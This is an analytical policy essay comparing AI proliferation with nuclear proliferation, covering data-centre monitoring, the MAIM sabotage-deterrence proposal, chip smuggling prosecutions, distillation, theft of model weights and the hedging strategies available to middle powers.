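Satellite images can show how far construction of a data centre has progressed and help analysts estimate its power use, but they can't show the model inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example of each use. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, analysts counted the cooling equipment and estimated that the site could use between 200 and 500 megawatts. The published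 figure was 300.

The same study finds ordinary satellite images poorly suited to discovering data centres or following their daily operation, so Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt figure seems somewhat optimistic for analysts who have only public images and don't know where to search. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI, whose researchers look for American data centres, told readers that even a perfect analysis of a site may leave them "in the dark about who uses it".

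How a data centre is used matters more than the building itself. The same 32,000 H200s could be training a new model or serving 27 million people with an existing one, and from outside either would look like a data centre running at full power. A uranium enrichment plant can also serve peaceful or military ends, but inspectors can measure the enrichment in a sample. No comparable measurement from outside a data centre shows what a model can do.

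Outsiders can judge a model best when its developer releases the weights. An analyst can learn far more about a model from tests like CAISI's of GLM-5.2 than about a bomb from seismic waves. A state that wants recognition without giving away the weights can let others use the model over the internet, or publish a result that is hard to produce but easy to check, such as a mathematical proof. But all of this is voluntary, and a developer can withhold a better model.

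A state can therefore exaggerate its AI capability, or hide it much as Israel hides its nuclear arsenal, but with less effort. The Modern War Institute cites American surprise at DeepSeek's cheap but capable models as evidence that governments misjudge each other's progress. When someone first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every intellectual field, the institute expects no equivalent of the air filters that detected the Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Governments might take a long time to agree that superintelligence existed.

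### Whether AI has a threshold

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what a state gains by succeeding. The AI Frontiers essay argues that AI gains value gradually, while a first bomb transforms a state's position at once. If so, rivals do not need to know exactly when a state reaches a particular level of AI. They can respond as its AI improves, as they do when it modernises its army.

The essay allows for an exception if superintelligence gives its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else, which would make AI as close to all-or-nothing as the bomb is. But it calls superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven concept. The usual argument for such a threshold is that an AI able to do the work of AI researchers could design a better successor, which could design a still better one, so that a small lead would grow rapidly. The help that AI already gives Anthropic's researchers makes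 this feedback more plausible, but doesn't show that it would continue until one state dominated the rest.

Even a large lead in AI might take time to make a state more powerful. The Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and that how well a country could adopt them often mattered more than whether it invented them first. A model that could disable an enemy's command systems would be an exception, because an army could use it without waiting for the economy to adapt.

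### When a preventive attack makes sense

The case for attacking a project early is much stronger if it is about to cross a threshold. Let *p* be the chance that an attack would prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, *L* the loss the attacker would otherwise suffer, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Leaving law and morality aside, attack pays only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

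If a rival project's success would do a state twenty times as much harm as attacking it would, attacking is worthwhile whenever the chance of success, *p*, is above 5%. If AI's value grows gradually, stopping one project prevents only a modest loss, so an attack is rarely worthwhile. If there is a threshold, the loss, *L*, may be enormous, but *p* is hard to estimate because outsiders can't see how close the project is to crossing it. Analysts who can only place *p* between 1% and 30% could justify either attacking or holding back.

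States that attacked nuclear programmes had clearer targets. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before Iraq could start it up. Israel knew where the reactor was and wanted to strike before it contained radioactive fuel. The attack removed Iraq's nearest route to plutonium, but Iraq then pursued uranium enrichment in secret. Inspectors learned the extent of that work only after the 1991 Gulf War.

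Sabotage can be covert. Most experts attribute Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing operators normal readings, and it probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium.

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites, including Natanz and the underground plant at Fordow. The IAEA estimated that Iran then had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained roughly ten significant quantities of uranium-235. The bombs damaged the plants, but a year later inspectors still could not account for the uranium. In all three cases the attackers could identify equipment the programme needed, but the programme kept its knowledge and some means of continuing.

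### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that great powers restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers each hold back because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert cyberattacks, then bomb data centres if those failed. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations among the leading AI powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

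States that are behind can make this threat, since damaging a training run takes much less compute than winning the race. In the nuclear cases, states with stronger forces attacked excluded states to keep them from catching up. MAIM would also let an excluded state threaten the leader. China, for example, could respond to being denied chips by trying to stop the United States from turning its lead into permanent dominance. A small state could try the same but would have far more to fear from American retaliation.

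The Modern War Institute's point about observability is a serious objection to this plan. A government that cannot tell when a rival is approaching superintelligence may attack a harmless project or wait until an attack is useless. A large data centre is easy to find, but the decisive advance might be an algorithm that runs on chips already in use. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to be more open with one another so that they can recognise a dangerous project. That would help, but each side would have to share information about the work that the other threatens to destroy.

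Escalation is the other main danger. Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both do. An American president might treat the bombing of a data centre in Texas as the start of a war, even if Beijing said its purpose was limited. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building the largest data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how states would respond to particular actions. Distance would reduce the number of deaths but not remove the pressure to retaliate.

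Covert sabotage carries less risk of war but is a weaker deterrent. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, so a developer might mistake sabotage for a fault and carry on, or mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to reveal that it can do this again, which loses it some of the protection of secrecy.

### Attacks on data centres in 2026

States have now attacked data centres in war, but no public evidence shows that they did so to stop a rival from reaching an AI threshold. In March 2026, early in the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones struck Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. In September Amazon said it could not restart several of the damaged sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). The attacks had effectively taken its whole Bahrain operation offline (Haranas, *AWS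 ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026).

Iran also said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The claim came from Iranian state-linked media, but reports of Amazon's September announcement attribute the damage to the March drone strikes.

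Iran put some of Amazon's data centres out of action for at least six months, although it could not legally buy the chips in them or use the leading American models. Destroying a model would be harder, because its developer can keep copies of the weights in other places. Amazon permanently lost access to data that customers had stored only in one of its three groups of data centres in the Emirates, but customers with copies elsewhere still had their data.

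## Is covert procurement easier for AI than it was for the bomb?

Covert buyers of nuclear equipment had to order unusual goods from a few makers, and intelligence services learned to watch for those orders. Those seeking AI technology can hide among millions of ordinary customers, and they can copy software without removing the original. But they need hardware in bulk and have to keep replacing it.

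### The nuclear black market

The best-known seller of secret nuclear technology was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium. He took centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers home to Pakistan and used them to build the country's enrichment programme.

Khan later sold the technology abroad. His network supplied Iran with centrifuge drawings and parts from 1987, and North Korea with centrifuges in the 1990s. From 1997 it supplied Libya, which ordered 10,000 centrifuges and also received drawings of a bomb. His partners had parts made in Malaysia, Turkey, Switzerland and South Africa, among other places, and sent many of them through Dubai.

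American and British intelligence services watched the network for years and had an informant inside it. In October 2003 officials diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and handed over its records. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, about sixteen years after the first sales to Iran.

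Iraq relied more on front companies. In 1987 an Iraqi-controlled company bought Matrix Churchill, a British maker of machine tools, whose managing director was passing information to British intelligence. Iraqi agents also tried to buy capacitors suitable for nuclear detonators from a small Californian manufacturer. The manufacturer told the American authorities, and an undercover operation ended with a seizure at London's Heathrow airport in March 1990.

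These buyers were conspicuous because few honest customers want such goods. But intelligence services that spotted a buyer sometimes let the network run so they could learn more. Libya obtained such goods but still never got an enrichment plant running, partly because it lacked the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside each centrifuge.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled AI chips usually travel in finished servers, which any competent data-centre engineer can operate. A company outside China orders them, and intermediaries send them on under false paperwork. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the American prosecutions involve respectable-looking companies, South-East Asian transit points and relabelled goods. By mid-November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to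 a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and the Department of Justice (2026).

Prosecutors usually give the value of the goods, so comparing a case with a training run requires a price per chip. Internal records of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, list an order of 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Such servers normally hold eight chips, so each chip cost about $30,000, including its share of the server's price. The table uses that price where the number of servers is unknown.

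| Case | Size | Approximate chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas company, announced December 2025 | $160 million | 5,000 | Owner pleaded guilty |
| Super Micro servers, March 2026 | $2.5 billion | 80,000 | One guilty plea; a co-founder denies the charges |
| Taiwan, August 2026 | 130 servers | 1,000 | Nine people charged |
| California company, October 2026 | Over $300 million | 10,000 | Owner charged |

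In the largest case, the US Department of Justice accused a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two other men of diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Prosecutors alleged that the conspirators had servers repacked in unmarked boxes and showed inspectors non-working replicas in their place. One of the three, an outside consultant, has pleaded guilty (MLex, *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

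Prosecutors specified at least $510 million of servers that went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. That is about 17,000 chips, or roughly half of what a 32,000-chip training run needs. The $2.5 billion figure covers everything the South-East Asian company bought, and the corresponding 80,000 chips would be enough for two and a half such runs at once. Smugglers may also sell to many separate customers, while a large run needs its chips in one place or in closely linked ones.

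The other cases were smaller. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. In Taiwan, prosecutors called an Nvidia manager the "central figure" in a scheme to sell servers to Chinese customers. The manager was the first Nvidia employee known to be indicted over illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

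Chinese buyers sometimes disclose purchases of restricted chips in public records, whereas nobody would have published a tender for bomb detonators. Reuters searched Chinese procurement documents in 2024 and found that the Harbin Institute of Technology had bought six of Nvidia's A100 chips in May 2023, and that the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China had bought one. Both universities were on US export blacklists. So few chips don't matter for training a frontier model, but the purchases show how easily a single laboratory could get them.

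Estimates of the whole trade are very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for four large training runs, but the low estimate would not be enough for one. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, no longer disputes that smuggling happens. He told senators on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

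### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed could turn out to be a much larger case, but nobody has yet proved that it illegally sent any chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024. In June 2025 Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected its premises. The Justice Department then took over and opened a criminal investigation. Since February 2025, Singapore has also been investigating suspected false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

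Reuters reviewed 110 entries in Megaspeed's records for 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion. That total overstates Megaspeed's business because it includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The largest listed orders for H100 and H200 servers come to about 6,500 machines, or 52,000 chips. Reuters could not establish which orders suppliers had filled, who used all the equipment or whether anyone had obtained the necessary licences.

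Much of the business may have been renting out computing power. The records repeatedly list a Singapore company owned by Alibaba as a customer for computing services, and until November 2026 Chinese companies could often lawfully rent foreign-owned chips. An investigator who finds a Chinese customer's name in a contract therefore still has to find out where the servers are.

One entry shows how hard it is for a chipmaker to control who buys its products. It records an $804 million order for 249 modules of Nvidia's GB300 chips, dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The seller was Aivres, a Californian server company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on an American blacklist. If Aivres delivered the order, Megaspeed got the chips despite Nvidia's refusal to sell to it.

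On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, the Alibaba-owned company and five other firms to its Entity List, so they need a licence for any goods covered by American export rules. Officials will review applications with a presumption of denial. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but contains no claim that any diversion occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. No charges were public on 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

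*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, and that Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. AsiaOne's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026) says Alice Huang is suspected of spying for China. Singapore says its investigation of her has nothing to do with espionage. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Jensen Huang denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

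Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, and the attorney general says the company is not a target. Fifteen security and AI policy specialists have asked the Justice Department to widen its inquiry to whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of smuggling, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026).

### Stopping the next shipment

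Since November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, which lets officials question a buyer and refuse a licence before the chips leave. Smugglers can move to a sixth country, although the commerce secretary can add countries to the list.

The exemption for companies with American parents may be a weakness. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in South-East Asia. A company with a Chinese parent does not qualify for the exemption, but it might obtain it by hiding its owner behind a shell company.

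Enforcement also requires staff. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that the bureau had a single export control officer for all of South-East Asia, and Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, still describes the bureau as thinly funded. American officers generally need Malaysia's cooperation to visit a data centre there, and they lack the regular access that safeguards agreements give IAEA inspectors.

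Location checks built into the chips would reduce the need for visits. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia has developed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told senators would help detect smuggling. But Nvidia presented it in 2025 as optional, and smugglers have no reason to install it. A compulsory check would work better, particularly if an investigation began automatically whenever a chip stopped reporting its location. It would do little about chips that have already been smuggled.

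### Distillation

A state with too few chips can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers. American companies use the technique too, often on their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and neither offers its models in China.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $800,000. Renting chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $207 million at the price assumed earlier. A company still has to train a capable model of its own before such answers can improve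 it much, so they cannot replace the training run.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

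Public evidence cannot settle how much distillation has helped Chinese AI companies. The number of exchanges with American models shows how much a company collected, but not how much worse its own model would have been without them. Kimi K3's lead over American models at building websites suggests that Moonshot did more than copy. A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind after American companies block distillation effectively.

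Khan's customers could keep using his drawings after his network collapsed, and a company that copies an American model by questioning it can keep the answers it has collected. But copying each new model requires a new round of questions, and the model's developer can see all of them. The developer can close suspicious accounts, limit how much each customer asks, or hide the reasoning steps that make the best training material. In response, the company can spread its questions over more accounts so that each one looks like an ordinary customer's.

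### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights, like downloading an open model, would save a state the training run and the research and failed experiments behind it. A model the size of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, fits on a few portable drives and would take a little over six hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

The owner of a stolen AI model would still have it and might not notice the theft. Nuclear smuggling also involved copying, and Urenco still had the centrifuge designs after Khan took them. But Pakistan then needed years and a great deal of foreign equipment to enrich uranium with those designs, whereas a thief with about 20 H200 chips could start running a model of Kimi K3's size almost at once.

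None of the best-documented cases involves a state stealing a frontier model. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online after the company shared them with approved researchers. The next year, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage to benefit China. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers, and could help a state build its own computing infrastructure.

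The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because a successful thief would keep quiet and an embarrassed company might too. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, and concluded that AI companies could not yet protect their weights against the most capable states. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, so that a thief would need more time and be easier to catch.

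A stolen model also loses its advantage quickly. If open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, a state that steals a closed model gains only about that much of a lead over one that waits for a free download. That lead may matter a great deal to a hacking unit but very little to a tax office. The gain is larger if the stolen model is one its developer has decided not to release, or if open releases stop.

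### Keeping a covert supply going

A state that trains large models on smuggled chips also has to keep the chips working. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a 90-day run on 32,000 chips would have about 700 interruptions, or eight a day. Engineers can fix many of these with a restart, but some chips need repair or replacement, and Nvidia will not service smuggled equipment.

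In China, other companies have taken over this work. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen specialised in repairing restricted Nvidia chips, and that one repaired up to 500 a month. North Korea and Iran have no comparable industry, so they would have to smuggle in spare chips as well.

A bigger problem is that chips lose their value much sooner than centrifuges. In June 2025 many of the centrifuges in Iran's enrichment plants still used the design that Khan had taken from the Netherlands half a century earlier. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, is already only about a third as fast as an H200, so a state would need about 100,000 smuggled A100s to do the same work in 90 days as 32,000 H200s. To keep up with the frontier, it would have to organise another large smuggling operation every few years, and each would give investigators a new chance to find an informant.

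A state that only wants to run a model needs far less. Twenty H200s fit in three servers, and replacing them every few years would take one small shipment each time. North Korea, whose hackers have stolen billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, could probably pay for the servers and might be able to steal a better model to run on them.

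## Can a state hedge by staying close to an advanced AI capability?

A state that can still buy chips and use foreign models doesn't need to smuggle, but it can prepare to lose access to them. Some states came close to being able to build a nuclear bomb and stayed there for decades. Staying close is harder in AI because the most advanced systems keep improving.

### How Japan hedges

Japan has the engineers, reactors and plutonium to build a nuclear weapon and has chosen not to. It extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, officially for reuse as fuel, and owns about 44 tonnes. Most of that is in Britain and France, but Japan keeps nearly 9 tonnes at home. That is roughly 1,000 times what the IAEA calls a "significant quantity", which is approximately the amount needed for one bomb. Rocket technology from Japan's space programme would also help it build missiles. IRSEM argues that Tokyo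 deliberately maintains this ability to build a weapon, partly to make China and North Korea more cautious.

The United States helped make Japan's nuclear hedge possible. Samuels and Schoff recount that Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, after long debate and after Washington had given it much more freedom to handle and reprocess nuclear fuel.

In *Seeking the Bomb*, Vipin Narang distinguishes three types of hedging, which Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, summarises:

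- In technical hedging, a state that faces no acute threat develops useful technology and leaves the question of a bomb open.
- In insurance hedging, a threatened state has a great power's formal promise of protection. It shortens the time it would need to build a bomb and lets others know that it will build one if the promise fails.
- In hard hedging, a threatened state has no such promise, but its politicians do not agree on building a bomb. Sweden in the 1950s fits this description.

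Japan is Narang's example of an insurance hedger. Whenever the region has become more dangerous, Japanese leaders of all parties have hinted that Japan could build a bomb, and the United States has renewed its promise to protect it. Satoshi Morimoto, a former defence minister, called the country's civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent".

Outsiders cannot say exactly how close Japan is to a bomb. Estimates run from about six months to several years, and Shaw cites the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that no general measure of nuclear latency is likely to work. But Japan's position is stable. A first bomb takes about as much plutonium today as it did in 1945, however much rivals have added to their arsenals since. Nuclear power gives a state trained staff, plants and a lawful reason to have both. Plutonium also keeps for decades. One of its isotopes gradually turns into americium,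 which makes old stocks more radioactive and harder to handle, but chemists can remove the americium.

### The proposal for "AI latency"

*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed that Europe learn from Japan. It appeared in May 2026, a month before Washington cut its allies off from two leading models. The paper rejects full independence, citing an estimate that a European digital industry free of foreign suppliers would cost $300 billion and take ten years. It also rejects relying on American AI alone, because Europe would have nothing to fall back on in a crisis. Instead, the paper recommends that Europe be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. In Narang's terms this is insurance hedging, with the loss of access as the condition for building.

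They expect a coalition of willing countries to do this sooner than the whole continent. Each member would need an organisation of its own with experience of open models, such as the AI company Mistral in France. The plan has five elements:

- A permanent laboratory would practise distilling, fine-tuning and adapting the best open models. Singapore's SEA-LION programme, which adapts models such as Llama and Qwen, is the pattern to follow.
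- Members would share high-quality data and enough computing power in Europe for serious training runs.
- Europe would train and keep people who understand every stage of building a model, so that this knowledge does not lie only with foreign companies.
- Governments would buy some open-source AI and routinely switch between providers, so that they could replace a model in a crisis.
- Members would agree in advance which events, such as sudden export restrictions, should trigger a rapid build-up. Ward-Jackson and McBride compare this to Article 5, NATO's mutual defence clause.

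The plan doesn't include a cost estimate, but the chips would be fairly cheap. In a crisis, the coalition would want to train a new model while serving, say, 27 million people with an existing one. That would take about 64,000 H200s, twice as many as in the earlier example. The chips would cost $1.6 billion to $1.9 billion, and buildings, electricity and staff would be extra. The coalition would have to buy the chips early, because a US government that withdraws models may also withhold chips.

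The reserve of chips would age, but its owners could rent it out until they needed it. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* reports that rental prices were rising even for older chips in Nvidia's Hopper range, which includes the H200.

During the eighteen-day cutoff in June, switching to an open model would have helped sooner than training a new one. A ministry that had practised switching could have done it by the first evening, while a coalition that started a 90-day training run on the first day would have finished more than two months after the models came back.

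### How quickly a hedge loses value

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. If that rate holds, a system *m* months behind the leader has a time horizon 2^(*m* ÷ 3.6) times shorter.

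| Months behind | How many times shorter | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 27 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 | 102 | 16 minutes |

Open models are about six months behind the leading models, and European companies' models are six to twelve months behind. If a state stays six months behind, its model improves as fast as the leader's and the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, but it falls further behind if it stores a model and stops updating it.

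The frontier also advances while a state is building. Suppose a coalition loses access today and takes nine months to train a model as good as today's best. By then the best open model, still six months behind the frontier, is as good as the best model was three months after the cutoff. The coalition has spent a great deal of money on a model three months behind one it could download for free. Its ability to train models is therefore worth having mainly in case open releases stop, or if it does not trust the Chinese companies that publish the best open models.

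The ratio in the table is more reliable than the hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the doubling time is off by up to 10%, a system twelve months behind has a time horizon 8 to 13 times shorter than the leader's.

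However, a tenfold difference in task length does not always mean the same difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. The drop from 27 hours to 2.7 hours is well above 30 minutes, so it probably reflects a real loss of ability.

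*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more basic objection by comparing extrapolations of METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. If time horizons in ordinary work doubled only once a year, a system twelve months behind would handle tasks half as long as the leading system could, rather than a tenth as long.

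The two sets of figures cover different kinds of work. METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with answers that a computer can check, while much of the work inside a company has no such answer. A tax office's work is probably more like the company's. Finding flaws in software is closer to METR's tasks, and a twelve-month lag there would do a state far more harm than a similar lag in its tax office.

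### What an older model is good for

A stored model does not get worse at translating letters or summarising case files, so one that is twelve months or more behind the most advanced models is still good enough for such work.

Falling back on an older model is hard for an organisation that has changed the way it works to suit the newest one. Suppose an engineering office gives its AI jobs that would take a person 27 hours, and then has to use a model with a time horizon of 2.7 hours, which means it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person that long. The office could split each job into ten parts, but if the parts are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand. Someone has to check and repair the work at every step, and the office may no longer employ enough people who can. A state that wants a usable reserve therefore has to keep staff as well as chips.

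The value of a few months' lead in research depends on what happens after a discovery. Leicht told Reed (2026) that the lead hardly matters if one country's AI finds a new material a few months early but the product takes 24 months to reach the market. It would matter more if AI also sped up manufacturing, because the leader could build, test and improve its products sooner in every round. The leader might also patent discoveries before others reached them.

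A reserve AI capability is least useful for defence against a rival with better AI, because a state that checks its network with last year's model may miss flaws that the rival's newer model can find. Japan's nuclear latency is more useful against a stronger rival, because a first Japanese bomb would deter an attacker even if the attacker had thousands of better ones.

### What the alternatives cost

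Some governments pay for national models. According to South Korean government figures cited in *Middle power AI agency*, a study by the Washington think tank Brookings (2026), South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, against 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Building them gives a country trained people and some independence, but the models are not as good as the best American and Chinese ones. In his essay on AI imports, Leicht warns that such projects fail slowly, because ministers who have spent hundreds of millions on a national champion are reluctant to admit that it will not reach the frontier, and may push hospitals and companies to use its inferior product.

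Several countries could instead build a frontier model together. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years and calls the figures informed guesses.

| Item | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to limit opposition at home, such as energy subsidies | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | 65 |
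| Computing power until the new data centres open | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents for research | 3 |

The project would need about 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5 to 6 gigawatts. That is more than 90 times as many chips as in the 32,000-chip example, and each one is faster. Leicht says the project would need so many because the final training run is a small part of the work, and researchers also need chips for experiments and for the AI agents that write much of their code. If all went well, the project might have a frontier model about two years after its launch. Leicht expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

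The coalition would have plenty of researchers to recruit. According to the Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But the chips and the best coding agents are American, so Washington could stop the project early. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would risk their relations with the United States by joining, and doesn't expect any government to pay its share.

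Leicht also argues against a cheaper project that stays a few months behind the frontier. In Leicht's view, if Washington withholds the best models and they prove decisive, a slightly weaker model is useless, and if Washington does not withhold them, countries can import them. This argument leaves out what happened in June, when access stopped without warning and then resumed. A reserve is most useful in interruptions like that one. Leicht accepts this point in the essay on imports, which suggests that European allies keep a company such as Mistral as a shared fallback. Ward-Jackson (blogging as guywj) replied in *The Future's Not Set* that the countries should first pool their bargaining power, and build a frontier model later if that failed.

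The cheapest option is to adopt foreign AI and keep no reserve. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, at integrating frontier AI into their governments and economies. Forethought, a research group, argues that the more a country uses a company's models, the more the company loses by cutting it off. That may restrain the company, but the order to cut off access in June came from the US government.

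Countries can reduce the risk by buying from several suppliers. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists this as one of four strategies, along with specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with one of the two AI superpowers and sharing control with other countries. Having several suppliers protects a state against losing one of them, but a state that avoids Chinese models will find few alternatives near the frontier that the US government cannot restrict.

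### When each strategy makes sense

The best choice depends on how AI develops. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describe four scenarios based on the speed of progress at the frontier and the size of the frontier premium. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the premium is large, leading companies prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and the US government restricts the most powerful systems. The other three scenarios are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

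Applied to the costs above, the two variables suggest different strategies.

| Progress | Premium | Strategy that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Small | Adopt widely and keep a small reserve of chips and open models |
| Fast | Small | Adopt widely, update the reserve every few months and practise switching |
| Slow | Large | Prepare to build, alone or with others, because the target moves slowly enough to reach |
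| Fast | Large | Secure access through bargaining, or pay for a pooled frontier project; a reserve keeps only basic services running |

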